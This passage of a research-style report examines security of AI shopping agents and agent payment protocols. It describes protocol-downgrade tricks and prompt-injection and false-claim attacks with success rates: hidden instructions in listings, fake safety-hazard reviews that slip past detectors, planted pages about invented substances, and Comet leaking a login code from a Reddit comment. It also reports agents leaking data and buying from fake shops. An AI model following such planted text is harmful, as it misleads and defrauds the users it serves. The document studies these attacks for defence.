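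A developer who reviews one component at a time may miss this weakness. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner with three kinds of check and ran each five times on a test system that contained the weakness. Source code inspection and simulated attacks missed it every time. The third check compared the tool formats and rules that the different parties used for the same transaction, and it found the weakness in all five runs.

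Assigning a name to a server establishes who answers a call, but the answer may still be harmful. Researchers have found malicious tool packages in public use, and a tool's rightful owner can change its description after a developer has approved it. Aviv and colleagues also recommend fixing the expected format of each tool's inputs and outputs. An operator can likewise store a hash of each approved description and treat any change as a new tool that needs review.

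### When the connection silently loses AP2

A merchant's agent card lists AP2 by an identifier that looks like a web address. The fall-back to version 0.1 mentioned earlier begins when a shopping agent doesn't require an exact match for this identifier. In the demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, an attacker was the first to answer the discovery request and sent a card whose identifier was one character off the real one. The agent connected to the attacker's endpoint.

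All this happened before anyone had signed a cart or a mandate. Every later signature check passed, and neither the shopper nor the merchant saw the change. A badly written agent may even continue without AP2 if it finds no matching identifier. A2A lets a merchant mark an extension as required, but an attacker who writes the card can leave that mark out.

The agent should therefore compare the identifier character by character with a stored value, or take it from a card whose signature it has verified. If the match fails, the agent should stop, because an automatic fall-back would give an attacker the connection that the check was supposed to prevent. Some honest merchants will not yet support the current version, so the operator has to decide beforehand how to handle those sales, for example by sending the user to the shop's ordinary checkout page.

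Version choice needs the same care in UCP. A merchant that still supports older versions should list them in its profile, according to the Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) specification dated April 8. This helps agents that have not updated, but an operator should set the oldest version its agent may accept rather than leave that choice to the merchant.

### How a signed request identifies an agent

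Merchants have traditionally used three weaker methods to recognize automated visitors. The program identifies itself in a line of text called a user-agent string, the merchant checks the program's network address against a list of known ones, or the two share a secret key. IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), a draft from the main standards body for the internet, finds that each falls short in security, scale or ease of management. Any program can copy another's user-agent string. Network addresses change, and unrelated customers of a cloud provider may share them.

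Shared secrets can leak. CoralOS includes an agent's secret in the web address of each connection and logs those addresses by default. Louck recovered one agent's secret from the log 138 milliseconds after the session began, and the server then accepted Louck as that agent. If the agent signs its requests instead, the private key never leaves the agent's side, and someone who reads the log sees only a signature on a request already sent.

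RFC 9421, an IETF standard from 2024, defines how to sign a web request. Suppose the agent asks the shop to open a checkout for one pair of Blue Runner Pros:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a web address it controls.
2. The agent writes the request and computes a hash of its body, which contains the shoe, the size and the quantity.
3. It lists the parts that the signature will cover, such as the type of request, the shop's host name, the path and the hash. It adds the time, an expiry, a one-time value and an identifier for the key.
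4. It signs this list together with the values, then attaches the list and the signature to the request.
5. The shop's server finds the public key, either at the published address or in a saved copy.
6. The server rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature. It also hashes the body and compares the result with the hash in the request.
7. It rejects the request if the expiry has passed or if it has seen the one-time value before.
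8. It looks up the signer in the shop's own rules and decides what that agent may do.

Step 6 fails if someone changes the quantity from one to ten in transit, and step 7 fails if someone sends a copy of the request the next day. The host name matters because a dishonest shop could otherwise forward the agent's signed request to a different shop.

The standard leaves each application to decide which parts an agent must sign and where the merchant finds the key. These choices determine how much protection a merchant gets.

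Web Bot Auth, the IETF project behind the draft on bots, lets an agent include a pointer to its operator's published keys in each request, so a website can identify the agent without a prior arrangement. The signature may cover little more than the website's host name and that pointer, which is enough to identify a visitor to an ordinary web page but doesn't protect the contents of a cart. The scheme is still a draft, and its details may change.

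The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) applies RFC 9421, a standard for signing HTTP messages, to purchases. UCP's *Message Signatures* says this protects against impersonation, tampering, replay and the reuse of a signed message for a different operation. An earlier design signed only the body of a message, so the signature did not tie the message to its intended address or operation. According to a revision note in the UCP project, the signature also covers the request type, the path, the address of the agent's profile and a key that guards against duplicate requests.

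The merchant uses the profile address to find the agent's public keys, but the address alone doesn't identify the agent. Shopify, for example, hosts ready-made agent profiles that any developer can cite in a test. The merchant also has to check the signature against the keys listed in the profile.

Merchants may also authenticate agents with API keys, OAuth or certificates instead of signed messages. For requests sent over MCP, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) recommends that platforms authenticate agents but does not require it, so a shop that "supports UCP" might not check agents' identities at all. Anyone assessing a deployment should ask which method it uses and what happens to a request that fails the check.

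Replacing keys is another weak spot. UCP's key format has no field for a key's age, so a merchant accepts a signature from any key in the agent's profile. If someone steals a key, the operator has to delete it from the profile. Even then, the thief can keep using it at any merchant that still relies on a saved copy of the profile. Keeping saved copies for only a short time reduces this risk but requires more frequent lookups.

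Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, released in October 2025, builds on the same signed requests as Web Bot Auth, but Visa also vouches for the agents. It approves them and makes their public keys available to merchants. The signature includes a label that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, and the agent can attach signed details about the customer and the payment method. A small shop that trusts Visa doesn't have to investigate every company that runs an agent, but it depends on how well Visa vets agents and how quickly it withdraws approval from those that misbehave.

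### What a verified agent identity leaves open

A valid signature shows that software with access to a particular key sent the request. If a malicious listing causes the model to order the wrong shoes, the ordinary code around the model will still sign the order.

The signature also doesn't show that the user agreed to the purchase. If a well-known company's agent sends a correctly signed request for ten pairs when the user wanted one, the merchant knows whose agent sent it, but only the Checkout Mandate shows what the user authorized. In the human-not-present flow, a merchant that accepts the web request's signature in place of the Checkout Mandate also fails to check the agent's key against the one in the user's open mandate. Linking a shopper's account to an agent doesn't show the user's agreement either, because an access token shows what the agent may do in the account, not what the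 user wants to buy today.

Aviv and colleagues identify further limits in how AP2 systems handle keys. If a key identifier doesn't state the key's role, a verifier may accept a merchant's key where it should require a credential provider's. If several specialist agents share one company identity, the signature may not show which of them acted. AP2 messages also carry no signature that proves the sender's role, so a secure connection alone may not stop one participant from sending a status reply in another's name. To close these gaps, AP2 systems should make each key valid for only one named role and sign all other messages the way Aviv and colleagues recommend signing tool calls.

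Attackers can also obtain keys. The catalogue by Aviv and colleagues includes keys stolen from a compromised computer, keys that are easy to guess because the software generated them badly, and secrets that developers leave in shared code. In each case, the attacker can produce valid signatures. Hardware that signs without releasing the key makes the key much harder to copy, but an attacker who controls the computer may still be able to request signatures from the hardware.

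After these checks, the merchant still has to decide whether to do business with the agent. UCP's developers recommend a list of trusted profiles. Such a list keeps out unknown fraudsters, but it also keeps out honest newcomers, and a large merchant can use it to exclude competitors' agents it would rather not serve. The risk of being excluded by a competitor helps explain why some companies do not want their agents to identify themselves.

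### Amazon, Perplexity and agents that stay anonymous

Every scheme above works only if the agent cooperates. A merchant can reject unsigned requests at an address meant only for agents, but on the merchant's public website, an agent that uses a browser and doesn't identify itself can look like any other customer. The legal dispute between Amazon and Perplexity concerns this kind of agent. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can enter a user's password-protected Amazon account and buy things at the user's direction, without an open commerce protocol.

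Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and limit them to the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Before Perplexity released its AI assistant Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Perplexity declined to add a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognize and block Comet. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

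In a letter sent days before the suit, Amazon (2025) argued that identification lets a service monitor agents and restrict those that spoil the shopping experience or put customers' private data at risk. It also gives the service someone to contact when an agent causes trouble. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Amazon accused Perplexity of deliberately concealing the assistant's activity and compared its conduct to trespassing with code instead of a lockpick.

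Perplexity called the legal threat bullying and an attack on users' freedom to choose an assistant. It also said Amazon had a commercial motive because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with", according to Shepparton News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. The digital-rights group EFF told the appeals court that Perplexity had not itself accessed Amazon's computers, because users operate the tool.

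The courts have disagreed. On March 9, 2026, a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, finding that a user's permission could not replace Amazon's, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Ninth Circuit paused the order within eight days, before it could take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). On August 4, it threw out the injunction, holding that the users, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes this as the first federal appeals ruling on how the anti-hacking law applies to AI agents. The court left the ruling in place on September 10 after a further challenge by Amazon, according to MediaPost's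 *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The court ruled only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, and the case returned to the lower court. The ruling did not establish a general right to shop anonymously through an agent. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the court did not decide whether Perplexity acted without authorization or whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss that the law requires. The firm adds that the outcome for another product may depend on its technical design, including how much autonomy the agent has.

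*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Whether Amazon could enforce its identification rule as a term of use was still an open question at the time.

Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, which it said are kept in secure storage. Amazon also complained that agents bypass the personalized parts of its shopping pages. It compared agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

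Both sides have a point about identification. A shop that can't tell agents from people can't apply special fraud checks to agents or contact the company behind a faulty one. But the user-agent string that Amazon wanted is weak evidence of identity, since a fraudster can copy it or leave it out. It works best for recognizing honest agents, and Amazon wanted to use it to block such an agent. Cryptographic signatures would stop fraudsters from copying an agent's identity, but they wouldn't resolve the commercial conflict, because they would make it even easier for a shop to refuse an agent's requests.

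Merchants that publish a UCP profile invite agents and can set conditions for them. Merchants should assume that some agents that arrive uninvited through an ordinary browser will never identify themselves, so fraud checks have to work without knowing an agent's identity.

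## Reading product listings that may be hostile

A shopping agent has to compare products before the merchant signs a cart. For the running shoes, its language model reads listings from several shops and picks a pair. If a misleading description leads it to pick the wrong pair, every later signature will still be valid.

According to Louck and colleagues, merchants in AP2 write each product's label and description and any other free text that a search returns, and they also choose the order of the items. A catalogue usually records who wrote each entry, but the same three researchers observe in *Standing, Not Truth* that this information disappears when the text reaches the agent. The model then treats a seller's remark about a rival as fact.

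Selling agents can create false listings without an outside attacker. In *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand market run by AI agents, the selling agents created 438 listings for items they had never held and 91 for items they had already sold. Buying agents also make mistakes with honest listings. *Shopping Companion* (2026) describes an agent that recommended a lizard repellent to a user with a toddler and a cat, and called it completely safe for people and pets. The agent had inferred this from the product's title, and the structured data did not mention safety.

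### Instructions, false facts and persuasion

Text in a listing can mislead an agent in three ways, and each calls for a different response from the model.

| Kind of text | In the purchase of the shoes | What the model must do to resist |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | The description contains a command to the agent | Follow only the user's commands |
| False fact | The description contains an untrue claim that a cheaper pair is no longer available | Check the claim with a source the seller doesn't control |
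| Ordinary persuasion | The listing has a badge, a top position or flattering reviews | Give these signals no more weight than they deserve |

Real attacks can mix these, since a fake review may contain a false fact. The distinction between an instruction and a false fact still matters, because AI developers train models to ignore commands in retrieved text, and a false fact contains no command to ignore. The agent also can't disregard every claim in a listing, because it relies on listings to learn what is in stock.

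### Instructions hidden in product data

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, January 2026) reports what appear to be the first prompt-injection attacks on AP2. The researchers built a working shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and always asked it to find basketball shoes for outdoor use. In ten trials with clean listings, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first. When the researchers hid an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. The ranking clearly contradicted the user's wishes in six of those trials. In the other four, the product partly matched the request, so it is harder to tell how much the instruction affected the ranking.

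In a separate test, Debi and colleagues posed as a malicious user and wrote prompts to obtain other customers' data, which the agent exposed in two of ten trials.

This is a small study of one model and one shopping task. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%, and two in ten with anything from about 6% to 51%. Louck and colleagues criticize the study for having no benign baseline, but a later version of the study reports the ten clean trials.

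Louck and colleagues ran a larger test in September 2026 on the unmodified sample code for AP2 version 0.2. They assumed an honest user and a malicious merchant, and measured three attacks. In the credential attack, the merchant instructs the agent to look up another customer's payment methods. In the cart attack, the merchant instructs the agent to change what goes into the cart, for example by adding an item, raising a price or redirecting the payment. In the selection attack, the merchant uses a false claim to make the agent pick the more expensive of two suitable products.

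| Attack | Model | Trials | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| Cart | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% | 42% to 69% |
| Selection | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% | 63% to 81% |

These rates don't show which attack is most dangerous, because the scenarios differ and the selection figure comes from a newer model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the selection attack succeeded only 23.3% of the time.

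The rates for the credential and cart attacks also come from the last of three rounds, and the researchers improved the wording of the attacks between rounds. The credential attack's success rate rose from 32% to 60% to 90%, and the cart attack's from 14% to 34% to 56%, with no change to the model or the scoring. The final figures therefore show what a persistent attacker can achieve against a cheap model. A company that tests its agent with a single wording will probably underestimate the risk.

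Results also vary greatly between models. Louck and colleagues repeated the credential attack on eight models, running 20 trials on each with a generic shopping prompt instead of AP2's. Mistral Large 3 leaked the data every time, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 95% of trials, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 90% and Claude 3 Haiku in 85%. Gemma 4 31B leaked it in 5% of trials, and GLM-5.2 never did.

A model that resists one injected instruction may follow another. Louck's July test of poisoned marketplace descriptions consisted of 1,440 trials on mostly older models. GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash and Mistral followed the injected instruction in 99% to 100% of trials, GPT-4o in 68% and Llama 3.3 70B in 10%. Claude 3 Haiku never followed it but failed the credential test most of the time. A supplier's claim that its model "resists prompt injection" is therefore of little use unless the supplier lists the attacks it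 tested.

Companies' AI purchasing agents face the same problem in technical documents. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), instructions planted in product specifications and similar industrial files succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials. The most successful kind, which made the model falsify data in its output, worked in 74% of the procurement trials. A buyer who reads only the agent's summary would have no reason to suspect that its figures differed from those in the original document.

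Such attacks sometimes fail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a report on a large public competition, describes a product page with a fake developer note that urged the agent to choose a pack of three. The agent bought the single pack the user had requested.

### False facts that contain no instruction

In the selection attack, the merchant's text contains a false claim about a product's availability or about which product replaces another. The agent reasons as usual from that claim, concludes that the expensive item is the better choice, and adds it to the cart at its listed price. Because the cart matches the listing, checks for altered prices or extra items do not detect the attack.

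Louck and colleagues ran this attack on 17 versions of Google's models, and it succeeded between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time. They also ran a related test of 32 scenarios, in which the text presents the promoted product as the in-stock successor. These five models appear in both sets of results:

| Model | Selection attack | Successor claim |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 67.1% | 100% |
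| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 50.0% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% | 28.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% | 0% |

Claude Opus 5 resisted the successor claim by treating it as something to verify. It declined to recommend the unfamiliar premium brand, checked availability with the merchant or suggested a third product. Kimi K3 also did well, accepting the claim in 3.1% of scenarios. Across the 27 models that faced it, the claim's success rate was 71.8%.

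The rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was at first zero, apparently a perfect defence. But a limit on response length had cut off the model's answers before the product's name, and the scoring program counted those answers as refusals. With a higher limit, the rate rose to 61.9%.

Some models that reject an instruction will act on a false claim that serves the same purpose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed an instruction to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios (8%), but acted on the successor claim in 9 of 32 (28%). The two sets of scenarios differed, so the comparison is rough. Gemma 4 31B showed a wider gap, though between two different attacks. It almost never leaked payment methods when instructed to, but the selection attack worked on it 67% of the time.

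The problem also occurs outside AP2. A false claim led the agent to choose the more expensive product in 30 of 30 trials on Fetch.ai's uAgents framework and in 29 of 30 on CoralOS. Without the claim, the agent chose the cheaper product in all 30 control trials on each.

#### Pasted text and fetched pages

Louck and colleagues also tested whether the safeguards in Google's consumer assistant would stop the same false claims. The assistant rejected their most effective claim in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat, but recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials when they had it retrieve an ordinary web page containing the claim.

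Three other wordings on fetched pages succeeded in 7, 11 and 12 out of 12 trials, respectively. A control page with the same two products and no false claim never changed the recommendation. The assistant's filter therefore seems to cover what users type but not what the assistant retrieves, and merchant text normally arrives through retrieval.

Switching to the premium model didn't solve this. The attack succeeded in 11 of 13 trials, against 0 of 12 on the control page. In one of the two refusals, the model correctly identified the page as a prompt injection test, but it followed the same page's instructions in nearly every other trial. With 8 to 13 trials per condition, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the contrast with the control pages is clear.

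Anyone who tests a shopping agent should therefore put the test listings on a page and let the agent fetch them. Pasting the text into a chat window could make a vulnerable agent look safe.

#### Claims about competitors

Telling the model who made each claim did not protect it in *Standing, Not Truth*, which tested agents that choose software packages. In the attack, a publisher makes a false claim about a competing package. It worked in all 72 undefended cases, and again in all 72 after the researchers rewrote every description as its publisher's own statement. The agent repeated the attribution but still reasoned from the claim.

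A valid digital signature on the package barely helped, and the attack still worked in 69 of 72 cases. In half of the replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

*Standing, Not Truth* proposes a rule that publishers may describe their own products but not make claims about anyone else's. A program can apply this rule without determining whether a claim is true, because it needs to know only who wrote the text and who owns the product it describes. When used to choose which entries to edit, the rule stopped 130 of 131 otherwise successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest selections. Across 13 other agents, deleting the offending sentences reduced the attack's success rate from 50.7% of decisions to 10.3%.

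The rule would probably work less well in a shoe shop. A software catalogue assigns each package to one publisher, but a retailer sells many brands and may legitimately describe all its stock. The rule would therefore allow a retailer to claim falsely that its cheaper pair has sold out. It also does not stop sellers from exaggerating the merits of their own products.

#### Fabricated safety warnings

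Anyone who can post a review can put text in front of an agent that reads the listing. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) wrote fake reviews that claimed legitimate businesses had a safety hazard and recommended the attacker's business instead. They tested this on ten kinds of travel service, such as diving centres and taxi drivers, with a quarter of the reviews on the page coming from the attacker.

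With fake warnings, the agent recommended the attacker's business in 60.4% of queries, close to the 66.0% for injected instructions. The warnings worked because they described a danger. Fake reviews that accused the same businesses of unethical conduct succeeded only 8.2% of the time, about the same as reviews that only praised the attacker's business. In most of the successful attacks, the agent ruled out the legitimate businesses and then chose from what was left.

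Companies often screen retrieved text with a detector that looks for injected instructions. The fake warnings contain none, so they mostly pass. ProtectAI's detector let through all the warnings and 54% of the injected instructions, while Lakera Guard let through 78% of the warnings and 16% of the instructions. An attack has to pass the detector and then succeed against the model, so Zendel and colleagues multiply the rates for these two steps. Behind Lakera Guard, the warnings would succeed 47.1% of the time (0.78 × 60.4%), compared with 10.6% for the instructions.

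The warnings also worked on released products that read a live page, in 20 trials per attack. Microsoft Edge with Copilot chose the attacker's business in every trial, Perplexity's Comet in 60% and OpenAI's Codex browser in 20%. Injected instructions succeeded in 20% of trials on Edge and in none on Comet or Codex. Both attacks succeeded in every trial on Brave's assistant.

If a search step chooses which pages the agent reads, the agent may never see the attacker's reviews. With such a step, the attack's overall success rate ranged from 1% to 57%, depending on the search method and the number of pages it returned.

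The researchers added a rule to the agent's instructions that it must find independent support before it rejects a business on safety grounds. The attacks' success rate fell from 68.4% to 3.6% without any retraining. But the attackers in this test didn't know about the rule, and one who did could try to fake the independent support as well.

#### When checking the claim is part of the attack

*Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which a seller invents a substance, plants web pages linking it to serious harm, and then truthfully states in a listing that its product is free of it. A careful agent looks up the substance, finds the planted pages, and marks down every competing product whose listing doesn't mention it.

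Davidson and colleagues tested this with real listings for beauty products, supplements, jobs and rental homes, seven at a time. They supplied the search results themselves instead of planting pages on the web. Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro were vulnerable in most categories, while GPT-5.4 largely ignored the invented substance. Within each model family, the stronger model was more likely to search for it.

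When asked directly whether the substance and the story behind it were real, most models almost always recognized them as fake, but they rarely used this ability while ranking products. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged the manipulation in at most 10% of cases, and it sometimes called the planted text fabricated but promoted the product anyway.

Telling agents to distrust unfamiliar terms wouldn't work well either, because new products and ingredients appear all the time. The researchers asked models to rate how real various terms seemed, then measured how well the ratings separated real terms from invented ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the real terms had emerged since February 2026, the models scored only 0.56 to 0.71.

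The listing in this attack may not break any rules. Davidson and colleagues surveyed 15 platforms and found that all of them require sellers to be truthful about their own products, but none protects AI agents that read the listings. The researchers recommend banning content designed to steer agents. Such a ban would be hard to enforce automatically, because the platform would have to predict what an agent will search for and what it will find.

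It is safer for an operator to choose in advance which sources can confirm a claim. A safety regulator's recall list is a better check than an open web search because the seller can't change the list.

### Badges, placement and other persuasion

Agents respond strongly to how a shop presents its products, even when nobody lies. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock store that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied the products' positions, badges, prices, ratings and review counts, so any consistent change in the agents' choices must have come from those features.

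They then fitted a standard model of choice to the results. Each product has a score, U, which combines the effects of all its features. The probability that the agent picks a product is e^U divided by the sum of e^U over all eight products. A feature that adds b to the score therefore multiplies the product's odds by e^b.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, an "Overall Pick" badge added 1.897 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds of being chosen by about 6.7. This raises a 10% chance to about 43%. The same badge raised a 10% chance to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4 and to 20% with GPT-4.1. A "Sponsored" label reduced a 10% chance slightly, to between 7.9% and 8.9%.

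A product's position mattered about as much. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to pick a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. GPT-4.1 picked products in the left-hand column more often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to pick products on the right.

Replacing web pages with structured data, as open protocols do, doesn't remove these effects. Position and badges still swayed the agents when they received a plain ranked list, which is close to what they get through UCP or ACP. Telling the agents to ignore position didn't help much. Also telling them to prioritize price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by badges, but some of the position effect remained.

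Sellers can exploit such preferences without deceiving anyone. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, and told it not to invent features. On average, the product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. Most rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised a phone case's share by 23.6 points. A filter can hardly block such rewrites, because they are ordinary marketing.

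When merchants also use agents, how quickly they make an offer can affect whether a customer's agent accepts it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) describes a simulated market, built largely by Microsoft researchers, in which customers' agents negotiate with agents for restaurants and contractors. Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepting the third. This gave the fastest business an advantage of 10 to 30 times over its slower competitors.

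The same study tested deliberate manipulation, including fake awards, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors and injected instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. GPT-4o and two small open models did much worse, and injected instructions often diverted all of their payments to the manipulative business. A model that resists manipulation may still choose poorly, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time in some conditions.

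Before the model sees any offers, ordinary code can reduce the order effects by waiting until several have arrived and shuffling them. The agent will still choose offers in one position more often, but no seller can reliably occupy that position. The code can also remove badges that the operator doesn't trust.

Repetition also works on agents. *AgentLAB* (2026) tested a shopping agent that, in clean runs, chose close to the cheapest suitable product. When the search results and product pages contained persuasive text throughout, the agent chose options that cost two to three times as much for the same request.

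According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), sellers can also subtly alter a product photo so that a model recommends an inferior product. One test compared a $50 watch with a $440 Casio G-Shock. With the original photos, every model tested, including ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, preferred the G-Shock. A filter that reads only text would miss an altered photo.

### Whether better models will solve this

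There is good evidence that training helps models resist manipulation. The leading models of 2025 did far better in the Microsoft study than small ones, and Claude Opus 5 resisted nearly all of the false claims that fooled Google's models.

Newer and more capable models are not reliably safer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite accepted false claims about three times as often as the older model it replaces, and Google's Pro models were among the company's more vulnerable models. In the study by Davidson and colleagues, stronger models encountered planted pages more often because they searched more.

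Louck and colleagues argue that paying more for a model doesn't buy resistance. One of their examples is weak. It compares two models with the same price, which leaked payment data in 95% and 85% of trials. Both failed badly, and with 20 trials each, the difference could easily be chance. Google's models are better evidence. The free-to-download Gemma 4 31B leaked data in 5% of trials, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite leaked it in 95%. The consumer assistant's premium model still fell for most of the false claims on fetched pages.

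They go too far, though, in suggesting that the vendor makes no difference. Recent Anthropic models did better than most in several of these studies. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was the most resistant of the six that Zendel and colleagues tested, as this table of attack success rates shows. The first two columns of figures cover fake reviews that cite an institution's endorsement or claim better service.

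| Model | Endorsement | Better service | Safety hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0% | 9.3% | 22.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 68.1% | 73.6% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.3% | 85.5% | 74.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 76.3% | 85.5% | 74.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.9% | 87.9% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (preview) | 90.7% | 73.5% | 86.5% |

Even Claude Haiku 4.5 was much more vulnerable to fake reviews containing safety warnings than to other fake reviews. Claude models were also among the most vulnerable to planted web pages, an attack that exploits caution about harm. Training seems to protect models against particular kinds of attack, but the habits it teaches can make them more vulnerable to others.

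Test results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September, and the 1.2% figure applies only to Opus 5. Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top between its preview and its official release. An operator should record the exact version it tested and repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

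A low success rate may still be worth an attacker's effort, because a false claim costs almost nothing to publish and every agent that visits the page reads it. Over 10,000 purchases in which the agent would otherwise have chosen the cheaper product, a 1.2% success rate means about 120 wrong purchases. The statistical range around that rate, 0.2% to 6.5%, gives 20 to 650 wrong purchases.

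## What published incidents show

Laboratory tests show that hostile text can change what an agent buys, but they do not show whether criminals are using it. Published incidents provide three grades of evidence. In a demonstration, researchers make a released product misbehave without harming anyone outside the test. Hostile content in the wild is an actual attack attempt by someone other than researchers, with no identified victim. In a confirmed loss, someone outside a test lost money or data, and the affected company or a public transaction record confirms it. The grades rank the strength of the evidence of harm, not the severity of the flaw.

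| Date | Case | Connection | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Comet reveals a login code | Browser | Demonstration |
| August 2025 | Comet buys from a fake shop | Browser | Demonstration |
| September 2025 | A tool package secretly copies emails | MCP | In the wild |
| October 2025 | Theft from users of 402bridge | Crypto service built around x402 | Confirmed loss |
| March 2026 | Web pages tell agents to buy or send money | Ordinary web pages | In the wild |
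| April 2026 | Two more searches find injected text | Ordinary web pages | In the wild |
| May 2026 | Transfer from a wallet linked to Grok | Social media bot with a crypto wallet | Confirmed loss |
| July 2026 | A fake software licence for agents to buy | Ordinary web pages | In the wild |
| July 2026 | Flaws in a retailer's shopping assistant | The retailer's own assistant | Demonstration |

No public evidence links any of these cases to AP2, ACP or UCP. Only the 402bridge theft is connected to an open payment protocol.

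### Demonstrations on released products

*Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib, August 2025) describes an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser with its own AI assistant. In their demonstration, a user asked Comet to summarize a Reddit page, and Comet followed instructions hidden in a comment on the page. It looked up the user's email address, requested a login code from Perplexity, read the code in the user's open Gmail account, and posted the address and the code in a public reply. Anyone who saw the reply in time could take over the user's Perplexity account.

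Perplexity's repair took several attempts. Brave reported the flaw on July 25, and Perplexity had a first fix in place by July 27. Brave found it incomplete the next day. A test on August 13 suggested that the flaw was gone. Brave published its findings on August 20 and later found that Perplexity still had not fully fixed it.

Brave then found similar problems in other products. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, could not tell from one of Brave's follow-up posts whether the vendors had fixed the two bugs it described. Sahib reports in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its ChatGPT Atlas browser. Comet has probably improved too, since it ignored every injected instruction in the 2026 tests by Zendel and colleagues.

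For *Scamlexity*, also from August 2025, the scam-protection company Guardio built a fake Walmart shop, opened it in Comet and told the assistant to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, Comet added the watch to the cart and filled in the saved address and card details without asking. In others, it refused or asked the user to complete the checkout. Guardio doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. It also reports no response or fix from Perplexity.

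This test required no prompt injection. The user was already on the fake site when Comet took over, so the test measured only whether Comet would notice the fraud. In a second test, Comet opened a link in a fake bank email and helped the user fill in the login form on a real phishing page. That page had been online for several days, and Google's Safe Browsing filter had not flagged it.

Fake shops remained a problem for agents more than a year later. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (November 26, 2026) reports that scammers use AI to make convincing copies of real shops and that shopping agents often can't tell the difference.

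The July 2026 case concerns a seller's AI assistant. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026) reports that Rein Security found a series of flaws in a major retailer's assistant, which Rein says attackers could use to bypass security controls. It is unclear what the retailer changed in response. In an AP2 purchase, a compromised sales assistant could pass false information to an uncompromised shopping agent.

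### Hostile pages and packages in the wild

On March 3, 2026, the security company Palo Alto Networks described live web pages with text aimed at AI agents. One page advertised running shoes for $45 and contained hidden text meant to make agents buy them immediately. Other pages contained text meant to make agents donate money, subscribe to a paid plan or send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Attempts to trigger unauthorized transactions made up 6.2% of the company's detections, compared with 28.6% for attempts to make an agent produce irrelevant output.

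Palo Alto Networks rated the shoe page "high" severity. It bases these ratings on what the attacker wanted, because it has little information about which attacks succeed. The rating therefore doesn't mean any agent bought the shoes.

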